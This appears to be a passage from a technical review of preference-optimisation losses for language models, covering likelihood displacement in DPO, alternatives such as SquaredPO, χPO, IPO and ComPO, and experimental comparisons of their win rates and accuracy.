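In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) connect likelihood displacement to the point where the f-divergence's generator is smallest.

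1. The loss contains only the ratios of compared outputs. One can therefore derive the same loss from a restricted RLHF problem, whose penalty adds up over the compared outputs alone.
2. In the restricted problem, uncompared outputs incur no penalty. Suppose one of them has a reward at least as high as every compared output. Moving probability to it from a compared output then can't lower the average reward.
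3. If a compared output's ratio is above the point where f is smallest, moving it down to that point lowers the penalty. For t log t, the slope is zero at t = 1/e, or about 0.37.
4. At any optimum of the restricted problem, every compared output therefore has at most 37% of its reference probability. This includes the chosen outputs.

For example, suppose a chosen output has a reference probability of 0.10 and the same reward as the best uncompared output. Lowering its probability to 0.037 and giving the difference to that uncompared output leaves the average reward unchanged, but changes the penalty from 0 to −0.037β, which counts as a bonus. Under the full KL divergence, the output that gained probability would add to the penalty, and the total could never be negative.

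The result also requires that the slope of f fall to minus infinity as t approaches zero and that f have a unique minimum at or below t = 1, and KL meets both conditions. The condition on rewards is also likely to hold, since a pair covers only two of a vast number of possible outputs. But the ideal policy for the full problem minimises the same loss, so the argument establishes what the DPO loss permits, not which policy training will reach.

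Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, whose generator, ½(log t)², is smallest at t = 1. The table compares this generator with KL and with the generator of chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which is t log t + ½(t − 1)².

| Ratio t | KL (DPO) | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.57 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 2.65 |
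| Smallest at | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1 |

With SquaredPO, the same argument no longer implies that compared outputs must fall below their reference probability, though it still implies that they can't end above it. Pipano and colleagues prove that the generator's minimum must be at t = 1 or higher to prevent displacement in this sense, but they don't prove that this is sufficient. The slope of the SquaredPO generator is (log t)/t, so the loss looks like DPO with β divided by t, and halving a chosen output's probability doubles its effective β.

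Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on preferences between summaries of forum posts. The table gives the win rate against the starting model on 512 held-out posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

After one pass, DPO was slightly but not significantly ahead of SquaredPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.6%, compared with 29.2% for SquaredPO, and the two nearly tied on MT-Bench. With more passes, DPO got much worse but SquaredPO did not. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen outputs that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO still made chosen outputs less likely, but by a smaller amount than DPO did.

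The new loss needs no extra setting, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of moving the minimum because Pipano and colleagues kept standard DPO settings, including β = 0.01. If the chosen output's probability stays fixed, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 3 once the rejected output is about 70 times less likely, while DPO needs it to be about 10¹³⁰ times less likely. SquaredPO therefore flattens out much closer to the reference model, and DPO with a larger β might have held up better too.

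### Outputs outside the data

The loss can single out good outputs only if the data include them, and changing the generator doesn't show which uncompared outputs are good. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that the data cover more of the high-reward outputs the reference model can produce.

Kim and colleagues also find that a training step raises an output's probability if the output beats its opponents in the data more often than the current policy predicts. At the start, the policy predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, B beats A 73% of the time and C 27% of the time. B's probability therefore rises if the data compare it only with A and falls if they compare it only with C. Adding better outputs to the data changes which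 outputs training reinforces, even if B's reward stays the same.

The theorem assumes that each output is affected only by its own comparisons, which isn't true of a language model. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, an output similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. With many pairs, many chosen outputs became less likely.

#### A penalty on large ratios

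χPO addresses outputs that gain too much probability because their learned reward is too high. The chi-squared part of its penalty depends on the average ratio t over the policy's own outputs, whereas KL averages the logarithm of t. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely enters the first average as 1,000 and the second as 6.9. Suppose an output's learned reward is 10β above that of an output that keeps its reference probability. The optimal policy under KL makes it about 22,000 times as likely as before, but under χPO's penalty only about 9 times.

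If the compared outputs come from the reference model, the average ratio also measures coverage. The penalty does little harm when at least one good policy has a moderate average ratio to the reference model, even though other policies that training could reach may have enormous ratios. However, the penalty also limits the increase for outputs that should become much more likely.

#### Who writes the outputs

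The other option is to collect better pairs by using on-policy data, which include outputs that the model is likely to produce. Such data worked better in earlier work on mathematics and general instructions, but developers must generate and label new outputs, and which outputs they sample can change which one becomes most likely.

Chen and colleagues' analysis of sampling mainly concerns IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared difference between the log-ratio margin and a fixed target, 1/(2β). IPO's ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(w/β), where w is the output's average win rate against outputs drawn from the sampling distribution. The coverage condition requires this distribution to give every output a positive probability.

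Suppose raters prefer X to Y 55% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time and Y to Z 95% of the time. If the three outputs are equally common in the data, and comparisons between identical outputs count as ties, their win rates are 53% for X, 63% for Y and 33% for Z. With equal reference probabilities, IPO then makes Y the most likely output, although most raters prefer X to both Y and Z. X comes first only if Z makes up less than a ninth of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution puts such a winner first for every set of preferences, but that each set has a distribution that does. If the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, IPO ranks the outputs correctly under any distribution that covers all of them.

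#### Repeated rounds

Online training repeats the process with outputs from the updated model, often using that model as the new reference. Under ideal conditions, each round multiplies the odds between two outputs by the same factor, so n rounds give the same result as one round with β/n. In the example with A, B and C at β = 1, the probability of C rises from 0.20 to 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.99 after five. The average reward improves, but almost all variety disappears. Repeated rounds also compound any error in the learned reward.

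Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training can also fail to settle. When the updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the current model, the policy can oscillate if preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto a few outputs if one order strongly dominates. They find the same kinds of behaviour in IPO and DPO, and identify settings of two controls that guarantee stability: the share of data from the current model and how far each round updates the reference.

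### Similar pairs

Filtering by CHES score removes pairs that are likely to cause displacement, so the model can't learn anything from them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep such pairs but use them differently in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. Their method, ComPO, first runs DPO on pairs whose two responses have log-probabilities under the reference model that differ by more than 3. They call the remaining pairs "noisy", although the labels may be correct and the responses may look quite different. ComPO repeats the following steps for these pairs.

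1. It makes between 1,600 and 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer.
2. For each change, it checks whether the chosen outputs in a small batch become more likely on average and the rejected ones less likely.
3. It adds up the changes that pass this test, subtracts those that fail, and moves the weights a little in the resulting direction. If too few changes pass, it leaves the model as it is.

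The method is called "zeroth-order" because it never computes a gradient of a loss on these pairs. A change that makes both outputs less likely fails the test, even if the margin between them grows.

The convergence theorem assumes that a hidden objective is smooth in the model's parameters, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the parameters change. The theorem doesn't assume that similar outputs have similar rewards, so it can't justify extending a label from one output to its neighbours. It concludes only that, with high probability, training passes through a point where the hidden objective is nearly flat.

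The theorem also assumes that the objective agrees with the test for every pair of parameter settings, which is generally impossible. Suppose the model can reach settings P, Q and R, where the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs are (−50, −50), (−49, −49) and (−48, −49.5). Moving from Q to R passes the test, but moving between P and Q, or between P and R, fails it in both directions. The objective would therefore have to be equal at all three settings, yet lower at R than at Q. At best, the assumption holds approximately for the small changes the method makes.

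An online version of ComPO, which keeps the policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, has a separate guarantee. The guarantee assumes local coverage, meaning that no policy within that limit makes any output more than C times as likely as the reference model does. The trained policy then falls short of the best policy within the limit by at most C times the root-mean-square error of its implicit reward gaps, measured on pairs drawn from the reference model. The KL limit doesn't imply this coverage, because raising one output's probability from one in a million to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely but produces a divergence of only about 0.08. The guarantee doesn't apply to the practical algorithm, which only shortens its steps when the policy drifts.

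The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, clear pairs only | Clear pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Dropping the close pairs made little difference, but using them through ComPO added 1.1 to 2.9 points compared with training on the clear pairs alone. On Arena-Hard the gains were at most 0.2 points, and the score for Mistral-7B Instruct fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. In one Llama example, a ComPO run raised the chosen output's log-probability by at most about 0.03. These small adjustments took a lot of computing power, as the experiments used 30 GPUs with 46 GB of memory each.

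For pairs of nearly identical texts, other changes to the loss have had mixed results. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) tests several on extracting structured information about patients' experiences from text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false extractions) of 70.2% on the broadest categories. IPO reached 54.5%, and Cal-DPO, which also calibrates the size of the implicit rewards, reached 66.8%. All three did worse than supervised training alone. DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the chosen output's probability, reached 72.4%, and the paper's own method reached 81.4%.

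### Does a more likely chosen output mean better answers?

Keeping the chosen outputs likely may not stop other good answers from becoming less likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, using eight random seeds. The loss combined length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. Most of the training pairs consisted of a long analytical answer and a degraded version of it, and the rest consisted of a correct and an incorrect tool call.

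The supervised term worked as intended on the pairs. The chosen outputs ended close to their starting probability, and the drop in the rejected outputs' probability accounted for at least 96% of the margin at every checkpoint. Results on three other sets of questions were less encouraging.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
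| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Correct answers became less likely on every task, although the chosen outputs in the training pairs did not. On the labelling task, the model sometimes invented labels, and it increasingly picked the wrong one. The preference pairs contained neither labelling nor extraction examples, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain why results on the two tasks differed. Yuan suggests that training on long answers particularly harmed a task that calls for a very short answer, but three tasks are too few to test this. There was also no run without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage or added to it.

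Yuan cites a broader comparison of losses, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026). Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 variants. DPO averaged 49.8% accuracy. No variant was significantly better after correcting for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

That is weak evidence that the variants are equivalent. ORPO (53.9%), which builds imitation of the chosen output into its loss, and DPO-Positive (53.6%) scored highest. Both discourage lowering the chosen output's probability, and their gains of about 4 points are as large as many published improvements. With five runs and a spread like DPO's, a variant would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li also found a bug that fed the data in the same order regardless of the random seed, and 12 of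 the 20 methods had identical final losses in all five runs. The SimPO result may reflect its settings, since β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 require a difference of 5 in average log-probability per token. In Fan and colleagues' earlier experiments, a required difference of 3 had already ruined training on data with small gaps.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that none of four variants, including IPO and ORPO, consistently outperformed DPO on open-ended writing. Its preliminary tests measured how closely generated product reviews matched real ones.

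Model size changed the order of the methods in Li's main comparison.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitation only | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Imitation alone beat every preference loss in the table for the smaller model but barely helped the larger one. SimPO, which has neither a supervised term nor a reference model, scored highest for the larger model. But these scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. With more lenient answer extraction, the larger model scores about 80.9% after SimPO and 80.3% after imitation, so most of SimPO's lead over imitation comes from how the model formats its answers.
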